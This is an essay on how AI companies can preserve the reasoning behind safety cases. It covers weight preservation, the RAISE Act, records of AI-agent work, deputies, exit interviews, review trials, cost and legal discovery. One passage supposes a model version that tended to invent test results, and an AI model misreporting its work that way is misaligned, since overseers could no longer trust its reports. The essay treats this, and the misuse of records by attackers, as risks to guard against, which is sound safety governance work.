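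Anthropic already preserves model weights, the first item on the list. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a "low-cost first step". It still retires old models because keeping them available to users costs far more, and its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers then lose access for comparative studies. The commitment doesn't mention test code, prompts or settings, although Anthropic may keep those as well. Without them, a preserved model could be tested again, but the test might differ from the original.

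The original text of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required companies to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed that rule and put no equivalent in the new transparency section. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March. A company could still follow the original rule voluntarily.

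### When an AI agent did part of the work

An AI agent might have written the hacking test, run it and drafted the record. The company should then also keep:

- the exact version of the model that did the work
- its instructions, and the files and tools it could use
- any notes it saved between sessions
- the full transcript
- a list of what a person checked, and how

If the company records which model version worked on each safety record and later discovers that this version tended to invent test results, it can find those records and check each one.

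Staff can reload a retired model from its preserved weights and ask it about its work. It will have no record of the work unless somebody gives it the transcript or its old notes, and even then its explanation may be a plausible guess.

Staff would learn more by having the model repeat the work. They could give it the original instructions and files 20 times and see how many points it allows for new tools each time. Nobody can do this with a human author. If the model's answers range from 5 to 20, the 10 in the record was close to arbitrary. If it nearly always answers 10, something in the files or in its training probably leads it there, and staff can change one file at a time to find out what. The model could still give the same wrong answer every time.

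Anthropic interviews models before it retires them and keeps the transcripts. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The interviews cover the model's development and use, and its preferences about future models. Anthropic did not design them to recover the reasons behind safety work, so a company that wanted those reasons would need a separate procedure.

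The owner and deputy of a safety argument should both be people, even if an AI agent wrote all of it. The argument may be about the model that drafted it or that model's successor, and a company can't rely on a model's assessment of its own safety.

### Who can refuse a change?

In the nuclear industry, the design authority can refuse a change to a plant. The EU code gives AI companies some of the same structure. A company can comply by making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks from their models. A different executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors how well they manage those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, reports to the board on whether the whole system is adequate.

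The code's list of responsibilities doesn't include refusing a change, so a company would have to add that power. At the invented company, Maya could own the claim, but a separate safety function would have to agree before anyone raised the 40% limit, changed the test or approved a tool that added more than 10 points. Other changes wouldn't need its approval. ONR also expects nuclear operators to decide in advance how they will resolve disagreements between the design authority and the people running the plant. An AI company should do the same before a release depends on how such a disagreement is resolved.

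The UK's AI Security Institute has described a similar check. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) includes a diagram in which the author sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for flaws and can send it back. The safety case reaches the person deciding whether to release the model only after the red team approves it. The institute also suggests that when someone publishes a new way around a model's safeguards, the staff responding could consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. Those staff will often be in a hurry and may never have met the author, so they need a record they can follow without help.

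Internal audit, by contrast, checks whether the system works. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors should assess how well a developer manages risk and report to the board. An auditor could pick ten safety records at random, ask for the evidence to be rerun, and ask each deputy to explain the limit. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an audit team and that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognize bad practice. An auditor who knows nothing about hacking tests might confirm that every field is filled in without noticing that the reason for the limit makes no sense.

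### Deputies and leaving interviews

An AI researcher may resign with a few weeks' notice or lose their job suddenly, as three safety researchers at OpenAI did. The overlap between an author and a successor therefore has to begin before anyone plans to leave.

A permanent deputy provides that overlap. The deputy should do real work on the argument, for example by preparing every second revision for the owner to review. This gives the claim a truck factor of two. OpenAI's retention figures imply that about 18% of staff leave each year. If people left independently, the chance of losing both Maya and Tom in the same year would be about 3%. The true figure is probably higher because colleagues often leave together, which is a good reason to choose a deputy from another team.

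When the author does leave, someone should interview her about her doubts. The Tennessee Valley Authority's interviews asked about knowledge in general, but questions about a safety argument can be more specific:

- Which number in this argument are you least sure of?
- What result would make you change your mind?
- What did you mean to check but never get round to?
- Who disagreed with you, and why?

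A departing author's exit interview shouldn't be conducted by her manager, who may have approved the safety argument and may also have to write her a reference. Since a dismissed employee may never give an interview, it would be safer to ask the same questions at every model release, when the author would also remember the work better.

### Can someone else explain the argument?

A company can test whether its record is good enough by giving it to people who didn't write it. For example, two employees from other teams could try to explain where each number came from without asking the author, then say how they would respond to three hypothetical changes.

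| Invented change | Right answer |
|---|---|
| A new tool adds 12 points, so the model scores 34% | The record is no longer valid, because 12 is more than 10, even though 34% is below the limit |
| A study finds that danger starts at 45% | The record is no longer valid. The new limit is 35%, and the model still passes at 22% |
| The company renames the model | No effect |

The harmless change helps identify readers who object to everything. If both readers miss the problem with the new tool, the record is probably inadequate, and the author can fix it because she still works there. The readers should also have time to challenge the argument. They might ask why a test with only three tasks of an important type deserves so much weight, or why two earlier models were enough to estimate the danger point.

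An argument can pass the trial and still be wrong, because the trial only tests whether people can follow the reasoning. Readers from the same company may also share the author's blind spots, as the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case shared a belief that the aircraft was safe.

### Which of these measures have been tried elsewhere?

Other industries have used several of these measures, but hardly anyone has measured whether they work.

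| Proposal | Closest experience | How strong is the support? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the reasons for limits | American nuclear plants lost theirs and spent heavily to recover them | Good evidence that losing them is costly; none that this particular record prevents it |
| A function that can refuse changes | British nuclear operators have one | Established practice, but its effect is unmeasured |
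| A working deputy | At Avaya, experienced colleagues took over most abandoned code | Indirect |
| Leaving interviews | The Tennessee Valley Authority used them | Established practice, but its effect is unmeasured |
| A trial by people who did not write the argument | Outsiders reviewed DeepMind's inability argument | One case, with no comparison |
| Work out the limit before reading the old one | None found | Inference |
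| Repeat an AI agent's work after its retirement | None found | Inference |

The proposals based on inference also take little effort to test. A company could try them on a few claims and count the problems it finds.

### Is it worth the cost?

Safety researchers are scarce and their time is expensive. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a model's abilities as the most costly kind, because they need specialists and directly delay releases. Records and trials would need the same people at the same time.

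Writing the records need not take long. If an argument has 30 claims with limits and each record takes two hours, writing them all would take 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's time. Updating ten records for the next release would take another 20 hours. Real records might take much longer, but one American utility that had lost its reasons needed 1,500 staff hours to rebuild each summary document.

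The total depends mostly on how many claims a company includes. The IAEA warns nuclear operators against trying to rebuild everything, and this probably applies to AI companies that try to record everything. They could begin with the claims that would stop a release if they were false.

### Could the records help an attacker?

A list of known doubts about a company's safeguards also shows attackers how to get past them. Transcripts of a hacking test may contain working attacks, and anyone who steals preserved weights may be able to run the model without its safeguards.

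Gomez and colleagues suggest protections for internal auditors, including different levels of access for different people, secure rooms, and limits on how long someone can see a file or how much they can retrieve. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an outside audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or have an AI system summarize material that can't be shared directly.

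At the invented company, all technical staff could see the limit, the reason for it and the conditions that would invalidate it. Only a small group would see the transcripts and the most dangerous doubts. But if that group is too small, the company could lose the knowledge again after a couple of resignations. At least two people in different teams should be able to open every file, and their successors should get access automatically.

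### Could candid doubts end up in court?

The legal objection is harder to answer. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. If somebody used the invented model to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could cite the author's note that danger might start at 42% as evidence against the company. The company's lawyers may foresee this and advise staff to write less. Authors may also censor themselves, and a record with only harmless doubts could mislead a successor more than an empty one.

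Existing protections cover only part of the problem. Under New York's amended law, the incident reports and certain risk assessments that companies send to the state are exempt from its public records law, but someone suing a company can still demand the company's own files. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't cover doubts recorded before any incident. Brundage and colleagues call for legal safe harbours that protect good-faith safety research and auditing without creating a gap in liability. It isn't clear that these would cover an employee's notes on her own company's safety argument.

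The confidentiality of legal advice may not protect safety records, even if a company has its lawyers commission them. That protection can depend on restricting who reads a document and why, and the people who maintain the safety argument need access to the records.

Leaving doubts out of the record has legal risks too, because former employees can testify about them and emails may mention them. New York's law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could more easily show good faith with a record that the author considered 42%, calculated that the model would still pass, and named the result that would change her mind. The company would look much worse if it had then ignored its own conditions.

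It therefore seems better to record each doubt with its consequence and the company's response than to record the doubt alone. Lawyers can help with the wording, but the safety function should decide what stays in. These steps don't remove the risk, and some companies will reasonably want clearer legal protection before they ask staff to be completely frank.

### Do models last long enough to justify it?

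Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a record that takes weeks to perfect might be out of date almost as soon as it is finished.

Companies keep using models after they release newer ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, so any argument for its safety had to hold for 22 months. At one major release every 110 days, that is enough time for about six more releases. During that time, users found new tools and new ways around safeguards, and some of the people who had assessed the model may have left.

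Much of a record also applies to later models. The danger point, the test's weaknesses and the reason for rejecting the harder test may be relevant to the next release, although the 22% score is not. A company can close a record once it has withdrawn the model and checked that no other argument relies on the record.
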